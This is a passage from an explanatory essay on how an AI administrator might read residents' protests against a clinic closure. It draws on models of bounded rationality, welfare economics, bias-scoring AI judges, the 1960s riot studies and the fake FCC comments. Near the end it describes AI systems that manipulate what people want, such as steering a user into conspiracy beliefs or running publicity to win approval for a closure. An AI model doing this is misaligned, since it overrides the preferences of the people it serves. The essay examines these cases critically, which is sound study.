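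In a simulated driving task with four possible reward functions, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved alike, so the observer learned almost nothing about their rewards. Among drivers who planned only three steps ahead, those who cared a lot about speed behaved differently from the rest, and watching this group of three-step planners removed about half of the observer's uncertainty.

A push towards protesting can similarly give an administrator more evidence. Suppose protesting carries a penalty of 3 units, so that only 2.7% of residents protest if the closure harms them. If residents also have a push of 3 units towards protesting, 86% protest if the closure harms them and 14% if it helps them. An administrator that knows about both the penalty and the push then gets over 18 times as much evidence from the average harmed resident as it would without the push, measured by the log-likelihood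 ratio.

The benefit depends on having the right model. Chan and his co-authors found that treating a biased person as only noisy could be worse than ignoring her behaviour and keeping the initial beliefs. Assuming a bias that people don't have can be just as damaging. Suppose the closure harms 20 residents who have no bias and lose nothing by protesting. On average, 17 protest and three stay home. Harm is then practically certain under a correct model, but its probability is below 0.00001 under a model with a push of 3, because the three silences outweigh the 17 protests. An administrator that ignored everybody would have left the probability at 0.20.

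In many cases in the simulations, an observer who assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one who assumed noise. But a model of loss aversion was the one irrationality that never improved inference in the random problems, and loss aversion is probably the bias that a designer is most likely to see in a protest against losing a clinic.

### Whether disliking a loss is a mistake

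Loss aversion is the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. *Human irrationality* represents it by replacing a gain of size x with log(1 + x) and a loss of size x with −c × log(1 + x), where a higher c means a stronger aversion. Suppose a resident gains 3 units from the closure because the new health centre has better equipment, and loses 2 units because the journey is longer. With c = 1 she is slightly in favour (1.39 − 1.10 = +0.29). With c = 2 she is against (1.39 − 2.20 = −0.81).

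A designer who regards the extra weight on losses as a bias will conclude that the closure helps this resident by 1 unit and that her protest is a mistake, while one who thinks the extra weight shows how much the journey matters to her will conclude that the closure harms her.

The same question applies to the push of 3 units. If it reflects a real attachment to the clinic, losing the clinic harms the resident by 3 units on top of any material effect. The closure then harms her by 4 units or by 2, depending on the material effect, so the probability of harm is 1 before anyone has protested. If the push is a bias, the probability is 0.20. Both models predict the same behaviour, so protests can't show which is right, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies. Even if the designer counts only slightly more than a third of the push as a preference, the closure harms her in both cases.

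Economists have the same difficulty when they try to measure welfare. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses a well-known experiment with coffee mugs. Students who had just received a mug would sell it for a median of $7.12, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. Both groups could go home with the same things, so the gap seems irrational, but the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

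If residents valued the clinic as the students valued the mugs, and closing it saved each of them $5, the closure would be a net loss to them at the higher valuation and a net gain at the lower one.

### What welfare economists do with inconsistent choices

One approach is to correct people's mistakes. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, in their book *Nudge* (2008), want policies to make people better off "as judged by themselves". They argue that people often make bad decisions they would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. An administrator that took this approach would estimate what a resident would want under those conditions and discount the resident's actual protest if it conflicted with that estimate.

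The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin also want to correct mistakes, but in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007) they argue that choices can reveal them if one adds a modest assumption about what the person wants. If someone bets on tails because a coin has just landed heads several times, and we assume that she cares only about the money, her bet reveals a false belief about coins. Few people would dispute that assumption, but it is much easier to dispute the equivalent for the clinic, that residents care about health and not about the building or the people in it.

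Infante and colleagues accept that some corrections are reasonable. If a customer buys identical electricity from the more expensive of two suppliers, it is fair to call this a mistake because she presumably wants to pay less. They see no comparable standard for mugs or snacks. In one experiment they describe, workers chose a snack to receive a week later. Those who chose late in the afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick an unhealthy one. The time of choosing seems a poor reason to want a different snack next week, but this doesn't show that the healthy snack was the right choice.

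B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel's *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009) is more cautious. It ranks one option above another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If her choices conflict, it leaves the options unranked unless there is evidence that she misunderstood what she was choosing. The paper's example is an American visitor to London who looks left, sees no traffic and steps in front of a car coming from the right. She did not want to be hit, and an observer can establish that she misperceived the traffic without deciding what she ought to want.

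If residents value the clinic as participants valued the mugs, closing it would be better than keeping it open if the saving were above $7.12, and worse if the saving were below $3.12. Bernheim and Rangel's rule gives no answer between those figures. This is awkward for an administrator that has to act, but it is correct, because the data do not show what residents want.

Infante and colleagues go further and doubt that there is always a true preference to recover. They argue that correcting preferences treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Economists have much evidence about the shell, such as limited attention and the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains, but they assume the agent inside is rational without a psychological account of it. If no such agent exists, an administrator that corrects for a resident's attachment to the clinic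 is replacing her preference with one the designer considers more sensible, rather than finding out what she really wants.

Thoma (2020) calls this a powerful critique. *The Econ within or the Econ above* distinguishes procedural rationality (how well a person reasons) from structural rationality (whether her attitudes fit together). It defends correcting preferences by arguing that an economist can apply the structural standard without assuming that anyone has a perfect reasoner inside them. This answers the complaint about psychology, but consistency alone can't determine whether to use $3.12 or $7.12, because a resident could become consistent by adopting either figure.

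Bernheim and Rangel's rule is the easiest of these to audit, because anyone who wants to discard an objection must show what the resident misunderstood. A false belief about the closure date would qualify, but a general finding that people dislike losses would not, because it doesn't identify anything this resident misunderstood.

### Turning the question around

In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) propose a test for status quo bias, which they define as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the existing state of affairs. They developed the test for debates about raising human intelligence, but it could also apply to a clinic. They ask anyone who thinks raising intelligence would be bad whether lowering it would be good. Anyone who thinks both changes would be bad has to explain why the present level is best.

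The discussion forum LessWrong has a page on the *reversal test* that quotes the reasoning behind the test. If a quantity can take a wide range of values, only a few of them can be points from which every small change makes things worse. It would be a coincidence if the present value were one of them, so the burden of proof falls on anyone who thinks it is.

A council could ask residents who oppose shorter opening hours at the clinic whether they would support longer ones, paid for at the same rate. If they say no to both, they might be attached to the present hours simply because they are the present hours. But they might also have good reasons. People have chosen homes, jobs and schools to fit the clinic as it is, so a change in either direction would disrupt their lives. An earlier council may also have chosen hours that suit people by studying when patients come. Bostrom and Ord accept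 that people can often meet the burden of proof this test places on them. Clarke (2016) argues that they overlooked one way of meeting it, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they recognise.

Objections to complete closure are harder to test. The opposite of closing the only clinic might be opening a second one, and a resident can consistently want exactly one, because the first saves her a long journey while a second would add little and cost just as much.

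A more basic problem is that Bostrom and Ord designed the test for judgements about what would be best overall. They say that someone's emotional attachment to a mug may be neither inappropriate nor irrational. People's emotional reactions to a change also count among its consequences. A protest often expresses this kind of attachment, so a resident who fails the test may still be right that the closure would harm her.

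The evidence that Bostrom and Ord collected can help a designer estimate the size of a push. In one study, Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers with a very reliable supply, 60.2% chose to keep it and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable supply that the other group had. Among customers with the less reliable supply, 58.3% chose to keep theirs and 5.8% chose the more reliable one. If the two groups otherwise wanted the same things, the Boltzmann formula separates the value of the options from the push towards what people already have:

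β × push = ½ × [ln(60.2 / 5.7) + ln(58.3 / 5.8)] = 2.33

With β = 1.8, the push is about 1.3 units. If it applied equally to protesting about the clinic, a protest would have a ratio of 1.56 and would raise the probability of harm to 0.28. This calculation is better than a guess, but the groups may have differed in other ways, and a result from electricity customers may not apply to healthcare. The calculation would also give the same answer if the customers had grown used to their supply and would have suffered from a change.

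The test also applies to the administrator. Bostrom and Ord note that opponents of a change can accuse its supporters of a bias in favour of the new. If planners argue that closing this clinic would help because residents could use a larger centre, they should be able to say whether closing the next one would also help, and at what point further closures would stop helping.

### Letting an AI judge look for bias

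A single push for the whole town is crude, because some residents may object out of habit while others have thought carefully. Horter and colleagues try to identify individual biased choices. In their method, an AI judge reads a question, the possible answers and the answer that a person preferred, and estimates the probability that a cognitive bias influenced the preference. They call this probability D and use it to set β for that choice:

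β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D)))

The threshold θ is the score at which β falls to half its full value, and k controls how steeply it falls. Horter and colleagues chose both by trying different values on questions with known answers. On their larger dataset they settled on θ = 0.40 and a k of 30, which makes the drop very steep. In their formula β cannot exceed 1, but the table multiplies it by 1.8 to match the clinic case.

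| Judge's bias score | β as a share of its full value | Likelihood ratio of a protest | Probability of harm after one protest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 99.8% | 6.0 | 0.60 |
| 0.30 | 95% | 5.6 | 0.58 |
| 0.40 | 50% | 2.5 | 0.38 |
| 0.50 | 5% | 1.09 | 0.21 |
| 0.60 | 0.2% | 1.00 | 0.20 |

A single protest can stop the closure only if its score is below about 0.36, so a protest that the judge rates as probably unbiased can still fail to stop it.

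Horter and colleagues tested the method on two sets of questions that psychologists and AI researchers had designed to provoke biased answers. The smaller set has 205 questions covering eight biases, and the larger has about 29,000 test cases covering 29 biases. They reduced each question to a correct answer and a biased one, and simulated human labels that favored the biased answer three times out of four. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train a language model with about 7 billion parameters.

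On the larger set, the language model chose the correct answer 67.6% of the time when the judge set β, about 1.8% of the time when β was fixed, and 42.4% of the time without this training. Fixed values of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1 gave similar results, because a fixed β weakens the good labels as much as the bad ones, so the biased majority still determines what the model learns. Choosing β at random for each question also failed.

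When biased and correct labels were equally common, accuracy was 82.7% with the judge and 47.9% without it. With five biased labels for each correct one, accuracy was 53.5% with the judge and 1.8% without it. When three out of four labels were biased, training with the judge raised a second language model's accuracy from 45.8% to 60.0%. On the smaller set, the method reached 49.2%, compared with 9–10% for fixed values. That was 8.3 percentage points better than the untrained model, but with only 21 test questions, the difference could have been chance. Performance on a separate test of truthfulness barely changed.

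These gains came mainly from the judge, since three-quarters of the human labels pointed to the wrong answer. As the judge for the smaller set, Horter and colleagues used GPT-5.2 Thinking, which gave the biased answer a higher bias score than the correct one 98% of the time. For the larger set they used a much smaller model, which did so 82.2% of the time. On the 21 kinds of bias where this judge was more than 85% accurate, the trained model's accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points compared with training on a fixed β. On the four kinds where the judge was less than 55% accurate, the gain was at most one point.

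Horter and colleagues also added random errors to the judge's scores. Even when the judge's accuracy fell to 57%, its correct reductions in β were slightly larger on average than its mistaken ones. For this check, they only recalculated β and did not train new models.

One experiment changed the formula so that the judge's score reflected only whether the situation was likely to provoke a bias, regardless of which answer the person had chosen. Accuracy fell to 9.4%, no better than with a fixed β. The method works only if the score depends on which of the two answers is biased. In the clinic example, a score based only on the tendency of closures to provoke strong feelings would discount supporters and opponents equally. To discount only the opponents, the judge has to classify opposing the closure as the biased answer.

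The steep formula would then determine the outcome almost by itself. Suppose the judge gives letters against the closure a score of 0.50 and letters in favour a score of 0.30. One supporter then counts as much as 20 opponents.

### Why accuracy on test questions says little about a clinic

Many of the questions in these tests have correct answers that don't depend on opinion. In a famous example that Horter and colleagues use, people read about Linda, a philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most then say she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This is impossible, because every bank teller who is active in the movement is also a bank teller. A judge that marks the answer as biased can cite the rules of probability.

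There is no such rule for the clinic. If a resident writes that the town spent ten years raising money for the building and shouldn't abandon it now, a judge could recognise the sunk cost fallacy, which means continuing something only because one has already paid for it. This fallacy is one of the eight biases in the smaller set. But the resident may also mean that the council made a promise to the donors and should keep it, which is not a fallacy.

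The method also uses known answers in ways that a council couldn't copy. Horter and colleagues used them to choose the threshold and the steepness of the formula. For the larger set, they also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to check whether the judge's scores were systematically backwards, and reversed them if so. A judge that consistently mistook attachment for error in protests about public services would need the same correction, but someone would first have to label 20 protests as biased or sincere, which is what the judge was supposed to do.

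Even test questions can involve a choice of standard. In the larger set, the "correct" answer is the option that the set's own measure of bias rates as least biased. For many decisions, the researchers have therefore assumed a particular standard of rational choice. Horter and colleagues similarly assume that people have true preferences that a bias can hide, an assumption that Infante and colleagues reject.

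Horter and colleagues acknowledge that reinterpreting people's expressed preferences always involves a moral dilemma, and that letting a language model determine the truth despite explicit feedback risks paternalism. They respond that they reinterpret preferences only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. They also argue that mental shortcuts can help people with limited time, but that a language model shouldn't pass them on to users who may accept its answers without much questioning.

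That defence is reasonable for the Linda problem. It is weaker for loss aversion, because the experiments show that people treat losses and gains differently but don't show which treatment is wrong. A misreading can also do more harm here than in Horter and colleagues' setting, because a resident whose protest the judge misreads may lose her clinic rather than get a slightly worse chatbot.

### How rational language models assume people to be

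If the administrator runs on a language model, it may contain assumptions about human error that no designer chose. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, tested five models from 2024. They first asked the models to predict which of two gambles people would choose in 9,831 problems for which they had people's real answers. They defined a perfectly rational gambler as one who picks the gamble with the higher average payoff.

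People's choices had a correlation of 0.48 with this standard. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the standard but only 0.61 with people's actual choices. When it was asked to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its predictions were less rational and closer to people's actual choices.

Liu and colleagues then tested the opposite inference, from choices to wants. They showed the models someone's choices between bundles of sweets and asked how strongly each choice suggested a liking for a particular sweet. GPT-4o's rankings of 47 such choices correlated at 0.95 with a rational model and 0.97 with people's rankings. People apparently also expect others to be more rational than they are. When the choices involved electric shocks instead of sweets, the correlations fell to 0.74 with the best rational model and 0.87 with people. Losing a clinic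 is more like the shocks than the sweets, so a designer shouldn't assume that the results for sweets carry over.

An administrator that tends to see people as rational would help protesters at first. Like a resident's neighbours, it would infer from her protest that she has something to lose. But if the same model also has to look for biases, a different prompt could lead it to a different conclusion about the same protest. An auditor could test for this by giving a language model the same letter twice, asking once what the writer wants and once whether she is biased, and checking whether the answers are compatible.

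Newer research mostly measures how language models choose for themselves. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports weak loss aversion in models that reason before answering. According to Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), larger and more advanced models give more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, but often rational answers in tasks about beliefs. These results do not show what the models assume about other people. But a judge with weak loss aversion might be quick to treat other people's loss aversion as an error, and a council should test for this before using a model as a judge.

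*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) fits one β to choices about gains and another to choices about losses. For people, the β for gains was moderate and the β for losses was close to zero, so their choices between losses were much less consistent. For GPT-5.1, both were very high, at 1,000 and 802. A designer who copied the human figures into the clinic case would treat almost every protest against a loss as noise, based only on an experiment about gambles. A designer who used GPT-5.1 to simulate the residents would make the opposite mistake of treating almost none of those protests as noise.

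### Anger as a supposed bias

A bias judge is likely to flag angry letters, because people often assume that anger clouds judgement. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan challenges part of this assumption in *The Aptness of Anger* (2018). She separates whether anger is useful from whether it is apt, meaning a fitting response to a real wrong. Critics often tell victims of injustice that their anger will only make things worse. Srinivasan replies that the anger may be apt even if this is true. Victims then have to choose between responding fittingly and protecting their own interests, which she considers an injustice in itself.

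Her argument allows that anger can be misplaced or out of proportion. An angry resident may well overestimate how long the new bus journey takes. But the resident's anger can also be part of her evidence, if people get angry mainly when a decision wrongs them. Suppose 60% of residents would write an angry letter if the closure harmed them and 10% would if it helped them. An angry letter then has a likelihood ratio of 6 and raises the probability of harm to 0.60. If a judge treats the anger as a sign of bias and gives the letter a score of 0.50, the ratio falls to 1.09 and the administrator goes ahead with the closure.

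An AI administrator that gives angry protests less weight would favour people who can write calmly about a closure, including those who have little to lose from it. Before designing it to do this, a designer should compare how often people are angry about decisions that harmed them and decisions that didn't. If anger is equally common in both cases, it doesn't help show whether a decision did harm, but a resident's other reasons for objecting still count.

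### When psychiatrists classed dissent as illness

Soviet psychiatry shows how far an institution can go in blaming protest on a defect in the protester. Andrei Snezhnevsky and his colleagues in Moscow developed the diagnosis of "sluggish schizophrenia", which supposedly progressed so slowly that a patient could seem normal. Its supposed symptoms included "reformist delusions" and a stubborn struggle for the truth.

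The poet Natalya Gorbanevskaya demonstrated on Red Square in August 1968 against the invasion of Czechoslovakia. The authorities arrested her in December 1969, psychiatrists gave her this diagnosis, and the state confined her until 1972, partly in a special psychiatric hospital in Kazan. In 1989 the Soviet delegation to the World Psychiatric Association acknowledged that the country had abused psychiatry for political purposes.

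The diagnosis implied that the patient would protest whatever the government did, which in a human model gives protest a likelihood ratio of 1. Protest also counted as evidence for the diagnosis. An administrator can do the same without intending to silence people. Suppose its model assumes that 10% of residents would protest against anything, while the rest have no bias and face a cost of 3. When a resident protests against the closure, the model raises the probability that she belongs to the 10% from 0.10 to 0.95. A second protest raises it further.

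A bias judge has the same flaw if it gives a letter a high score because the letter opposes the closure. The designer should therefore require evidence of bias that doesn't depend on which side the resident took. For example, the judge could score pairs of letters that give the same reasons in the same tone, one against the closure and one in favour. If only the letter against the closure gets a high score, the judge is measuring disagreement with the plan.

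## Deciding when protest is put down to false belief or manipulation

An administrator may find no fault in a resident's reasoning and still discount her protest because it attributes the protest to a campaign or a false rumour. The designer has to decide how much such a protest still counts as evidence of harm.

### Two possible causes of one protest

Statisticians use a model called noisy-or when several causes can each produce the same effect. Every cause that is present has its own chance of triggering the effect, and the effect fails to occur only if all of them fail. In this version of the clinic case, a grievance (the closure really does harm the resident) triggers a protest with strength 0.6. Agitation, meaning a campaign that urges her to protest, has a strength of 0.7, and all other causes together have a strength of 0.05. If she has a grievance and a campaign reaches her:

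P(protest) = 1 − (1 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.7) = 0.886

When a cause is absent, its bracket drops out of the formula. The probability of protest is then 0.62 with a grievance but no agitation, 0.715 with agitation but no grievance, and 0.05 with neither. The prior probability of harm is still 0.20.

| What the administrator knows about agitation | Chance of protest under harm / under help | Likelihood ratio of a protest | Probability of harm after one protest |
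|---|---|---|---|
| There was none | 0.62 / 0.05 | 12.4 | 0.76 |
| It had a 30% chance of being present | 0.70 / 0.25 | 2.8 | 0.41 |
| It was certainly present | 0.886 / 0.715 | 1.24 | 0.24 |

In the middle row, the protest raises the probability of harm from 0.20 to 0.41 and the probability of agitation from 0.30 to 0.66. If the administrator then finds the campaign's leaflets, the probability of harm falls to 0.24, because the campaign is enough to explain the protest.

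After the leaflets are found, the probability of harm is still slightly higher than it was before anyone protested. In this model a protest can never push it below 0.20, because a grievance can only make protest more likely. Confirming the campaign removes most of the evidence that the closure harms residents, but it provides no evidence that the closure helps them. Even with a confirmed campaign, seven protesters who decided independently of one another would raise the probability of harm above one half.

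An auditor should look closely at the assumed chance of agitation and the assumed strength of the campaign. If the chance of agitation is above about 0.18, one protest is not enough to stop the closure. A strength of 0.7 means that the campaign brings out seven in ten of the people who would otherwise have stayed home, which is an implausibly large effect for a leaflet. With a strength of 0.1, the probability of harm would be 0.53 even after the administrator had confirmed the campaign, and one protest would be enough to stop the closure.

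The model also assumes that campaigners are equally likely to turn up whether or not a decision does harm. In practice, organisers tend to go where people already have complaints. Suppose campaigners appear in 50% of towns where a closure harms residents and 25% of towns where it helps them. The overall chance of agitation is still 30%, but agitation is now evidence of harm, so the probability of harm after a protest with confirmed agitation is 0.38 instead of 0.24.

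### The "riffraff" theory of the 1960s riots

American officials relied on this kind of explanation in the 1960s, and researchers later tested it. In August 1965, 34 people died in riots in the Watts area of Los Angeles, and police arrested nearly 4,000. A commission under John McCone, a former CIA director, reported that perhaps 10,000 people had taken part, about 2% of the county's black population. It portrayed them as a marginal group that included newcomers from the South unprepared for city life.

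Robert Fogelson and Robert Hill called this the riffraff theory in *Who Riots?* (1968), a study for the Kerner Commission, which President Johnson set up to investigate the riots of 1967. They split the theory into three claims they could check: that only a tiny share of black residents rioted, that the rioters were misfits, criminals and outside agitators, and that nearly everyone else opposed the riots.

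There was already evidence against the first claim. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles had interviewed nearly 600 black residents of the curfew area about what they had done during the riots. The results suggested that up to 15% of adults, or about 22,000 people, had taken part at some point. The commission's estimate also fit poorly with the arrest figures, because it implied that police had arrested two in every five rioters.

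Fogelson and Hill used arrest records from several cities that had riots in 1967 to compare the people arrested with other residents of the riot areas. They used surveys to estimate the number of rioters per arrest. They left out young children and old people, who were unlikely to riot and whose inclusion had made the share of residents who rioted look smaller. They concluded that roughly 10–20% of residents had taken part, that the rioters were fairly representative of their neighbourhoods, and that a large minority of the other residents, and in some places a majority, sympathised with them.

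The Kerner Commission's own survey in Detroit supports the same conclusion. About 11% of black residents aged 15 or over in the riot areas said they had rioted. Of these, 59% were natives of Detroit, compared with 35% of those who had not been involved, the opposite of what we would expect if outsiders were responsible. In Newark, where the survey covered only black men aged 15 to 35, about 45% said they had rioted.

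None of this evidence is perfect. Arrest records show only whom the police caught, and people may falsely claim or deny that they rioted. A typical resident may also have joined in for the excitement or the looting. But a small group of troublemakers can account for a turnout of 2% much more easily than one of 15%.

The commission found no evidence that any organisation had planned the riots, but it believed militant groups and individuals had encouraged violence and helped create the atmosphere for it. It also documented widespread grievances about policing, jobs and housing, which an investigator who stopped after finding the agitators would have missed.

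### How much a crowd counts when people copy one another

People also join protests because others have joined, which makes a crowd weaker evidence than the same number of people who decided separately. Survey statisticians have a formula for a similar problem, which arises when they interview several people in the same village who tend to answer alike:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

In the formula, n is the number of people and r is the correlation between any two of them, from 0 (independence) to 1 (perfect copying). The formula was made for averages in surveys, so using it to count protesters is only an approximation. The table applies it to 1,000 protesters with β = 0.2 and leaves out the people who stayed home.

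| Correlation r | Effective number of protesters | Probability of harm | Closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | above 0.99 | dropped |
| 0.01 | 91 | above 0.99 | dropped |
| 0.1 | about 10 | 0.64 | dropped |
| 0.2 | about 5 | 0.40 | goes ahead |
| 0.5 | about 2 | 0.27 | goes ahead |
| 1 | 1 | 0.23 | goes ahead |

Even a correlation of r = 0.1 reduces the effective number of independent protesters to 1% of the crowd. That number can never exceed 1/r, however many people turn up. At β = 0.2, the administrator needs about seven independent protesters to drop the closure, so if r is above 0.144, a march by the whole town would not be enough.

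The source of r therefore matters. A designer shouldn't estimate it from how protests cluster in past decisions, because a harmful decision harms many people at once and so produces a cluster even if residents don't copy one another. Suppose residents never influence each other, have a β of 1.8, and face decisions of which one in five harms all of them and the rest help all of them. About 86% of them protest against each harmful decision and 14% against each helpful one. Across all the decisions, the correlation between two residents' protests is 0.40. With that value as r, the formula would count 1,000 of these independent people as 2.5.

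This mistake grows as residents respond more reliably to a shared harm. The formula should use only the correlation that remains among decisions with the same effect on residents. Measuring that correlation requires knowing which past decisions did harm, and no one can learn that from the protests alone.

The economist Charles Manski described the general difficulty in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1993). When members of a group behave alike, they may be influencing one another, they may have been alike to begin with, or they may face the same conditions, and data on their behaviour often can't separate these explanations. In the case of the riots, the sociologist Seymour Spilerman found in 1970 that once he allowed for region and the size of a city's black population, local conditions such as unemployment explained almost nothing about how many disorders the city had. He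 thought this pointed to a grievance that black Americans shared across the country. But people imitating riots they had seen on television could produce much the same pattern.

Something that affects turnout but not the grievance can help show whether participation spreads. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) used rain on the day of the first big Tea Party rallies in the United States in April 2009. Rain kept people home for reasons unrelated to their politics. Places that stayed dry had higher attendance, a stronger movement afterwards and a higher Republican vote in 2010, so participation does spread. A council could similarly compare later objections in neighbourhoods where rain did and didn't spoil the first meeting about the clinic.

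The formula may discount protest too heavily even when residents really do copy one another. A resident who joins because her neighbour told her that the bus to the new centre doesn't run on Sundays has learned something relevant. In Kuran's account of hidden opposition, people who join late had objected all along and were waiting for others to protest. They may have reached their objections independently, even though each person's decision about when to protest depended on the others.

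Whatever value of r the designer chooses should also apply to people who stay home, since they copy their neighbours too. With r = 0.1, 1,000 protesters and 99,000 silent residents each count as about 10 people. If the administrator corrects only the protesters for copying, it weighs about 10 protesters against 99,000 silent residents.

### When the protesters are fake

Some protests are attributed to people who never took part. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked for comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing down particular websites. It received more than 22 million comments, and in *Fake Comments* (2021) the New York Attorney General's office concluded that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

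More than 8.5 million of the fakes supported repeal and came from a $4.2 million campaign funded by broadband companies. The campaign paid marketing firms to recruit supporters online, often by offering gift cards or prizes, but the firms largely made up the responses and attached real people's names without their consent. The investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud. Another 9.3 million fakes supported net neutrality under invented names. A 19-year-old student submitted more than 7.7 million of those with a computer program.

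An administrator should give fabricated comments no weight, just as it should give none to the developer's paid demonstrators. But about 4 million comments were not among those the investigators identified as fake. Ryan Singel (2018) of Stanford University picked out some 800,000 with unique wording, which excluded form letters and most automated text. Of these, 99.7% opposed the repeal. The people who wrote them clearly existed, though they were not a random sample of the public.

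The FCC left the fake comments in the docket and voted three to two for repeal in December 2017. It reasoned that comments under false names had not prevented it from identifying the substantive issues. This was legally ordinary, since US agencies are not supposed to decide by counting comments, but it also meant that the number of genuine objections made no difference. A federal appeals court upheld most of the repeal in 2019.

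An administrator that does count objections can do better by checking which ones are genuine. If 820 of 1,000 objections to the clinic closure are fake, about the same share as in the FCC's docket, 180 are genuine. At β = 0.2 that is far more than the seven it needs, provided the people who sent them decided independently. The administrator can write to the people named and ask whether they sent the objections, which tests whether the objections are genuine without judging whether they are right. If it discarded the whole file because most of it was fake, anyone who wanted the clinic to close could get rid of the real objections by adding crude forgeries.

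### False beliefs, and whose facts decide what is false

A genuine protester may still be wrong about the facts. A belief model separates what a resident wants from what she expects to happen. If she wants a doctor within half an hour and wrongly thinks the new health centre is an hour away, she will protest against a closure that would help her.

Suppose that β is 1.8 and that everyone the closure harms knows it. If the closure helps residents, some of them believe a false rumour that it will harm them, and they protest as readily as if the rumour were true. With no rumour, a protest has a likelihood ratio of 6.05. The ratio falls to 4 if one resident in ten would believe the rumour, to 1.7 if half would, and to 1.09 if nine in ten would. So if an administrator assumes that more than a tenth of residents would believe the rumour, it will not drop the closure over one protest.

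Researchers have begun to infer people's beliefs from what they do. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) simulate a person who sees an object in a T-shaped maze and must walk to the arm that matches it. Her memory of the object can fade or change, but she acts sensibly on whatever she remembers. An observer starts with many guesses about how quickly she forgets and, for each one, many guesses about what she now remembers. After each step, it gives more weight to the guesses under which that step was likely. In simulations, fewer than 100 steps were enough to estimate her memory accurately. An assistant could then tell whether she needed a hint or direct advice about where to go.

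The method works because Zhu and colleagues give the observer a correct model of the maze and of how memories decay, and it knows which arm she is trying to reach. An administrator that has to learn residents' wants and beliefs together is in a much weaker position. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, even a problem with two situations and two possible actions has 11 unknown numbers describing a person's wants, beliefs and patience, and her behaviour reveals two.

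Economists often assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Under that assumption, no resident is systematically misinformed about the closure, so a false belief can't explain her protest. An administrator that puts protests down to false belief usually assumes instead that its own forecast is true and that a resident who disagrees is mistaken. It can't tell from her behaviour which assumption is right.

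The administrator's assumption becomes circular when the protest is about the forecast. Suppose the administrator thinks the closure helps mainly because it expects the journey to the new centre to take 20 minutes. A resident who takes that bus every week objects that the journey takes an hour. If the administrator treats its forecast as a fact, it must count her belief as false, so it gives her protest a ratio of 1 and leaves the probability of harm at 0.20.

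The administrator could instead treat what she says as evidence about the bus. Suppose passengers say "an hour" 90% of the time if the journey takes an hour, and 10% of the time if it takes 20 minutes. Her statement then has a likelihood ratio of 9. If the closure harms residents if and only if the journey takes an hour, the probability of harm rises to 0.69 and the administrator drops the plan. It could also send somebody to take the bus and time the journey.

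The British Post Office made the circular mistake for years. Its accounting software, Horizon, showed money missing from branches, and when the people who ran them said the figures were wrong, managers trusted the software. British courts convicted more than 900 branch operators, many on evidence from Horizon. In 2019 a High Court judge found that errors in the software could have caused the shortfalls. A human model should therefore list the facts it assumes and who supplied them, and the AI administrator should not use any of those facts to dismiss an objection to that same fact.

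Residents also have beliefs about the administrator itself. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, study how people's opinion of an AI system affects the feedback they give it. In one of their examples, a self-driving car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one away from it. The short road is better if the car drives perfectly and much worse if it doesn't, so a person's choice depends on how well she thinks it drives. In a human study, simple prompts about what a system could do significantly changed participants' preferences.

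Similarly, a resident might oppose the closure only because she doesn't trust the administrator to run the replacement bus. An administrator that assumes the bus will run as planned would put her protest down to a false belief. Dandekar and colleagues found in simulations that people are often wrong to assume a system will perform perfectly, because the system then learns to take risks it can't handle. Her doubts may be the most useful part of her objection. The experiment with prompts also suggests that the administrator could reduce protest by advertising its competence, without making the buses more reliable.

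### What makes an influence legitimate

Some influences change what people want as well as what they believe, so the administrator has to decide which version of a resident to serve. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) assume that a person's reward function changes over time and that an AI system can affect it. They say a system influences someone if her reward function develops differently from how it would have if the system had done nothing.

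In their main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first he would rate being shown one at −100, but once he believes them, he rates each further one at +100. A system that adds up his ratings as he gives them will turn him into a conspiracy theorist whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. An administrator that maximised residents' satisfaction could change their view of the clinic's closure in the same way. Suppose residents would rate the closure at −1 in the first year, a publicity campaign would make them rate it at +1 in each later year, and they would rate keeping the clinic at 0 every year. Over three years, closing the clinic and running the campaign scores +1, while keeping the clinic scores 0.

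Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose judgement counts, and find that each either rewards undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. The table applies five of them to the clinic.

| Whose judgement counts | What the rule does in the clinic case |
|---|---|
| Residents as they are at each moment | Rewards the administrator for talking residents round after the closure |
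| Residents as they are at the end | Rewards this even more, because earlier objections count for nothing |
| Residents as they were at the start | Ignores anyone who changes her mind later, even for a good reason |
| Residents as they would have become without the administrator | Gives no credit for anything they learn from it, and someone has to guess what they would have thought |
| Every version of the residents that the administrator could bring about | Allows the closure only if none of them would rate it below doing nothing, so often nothing happens |

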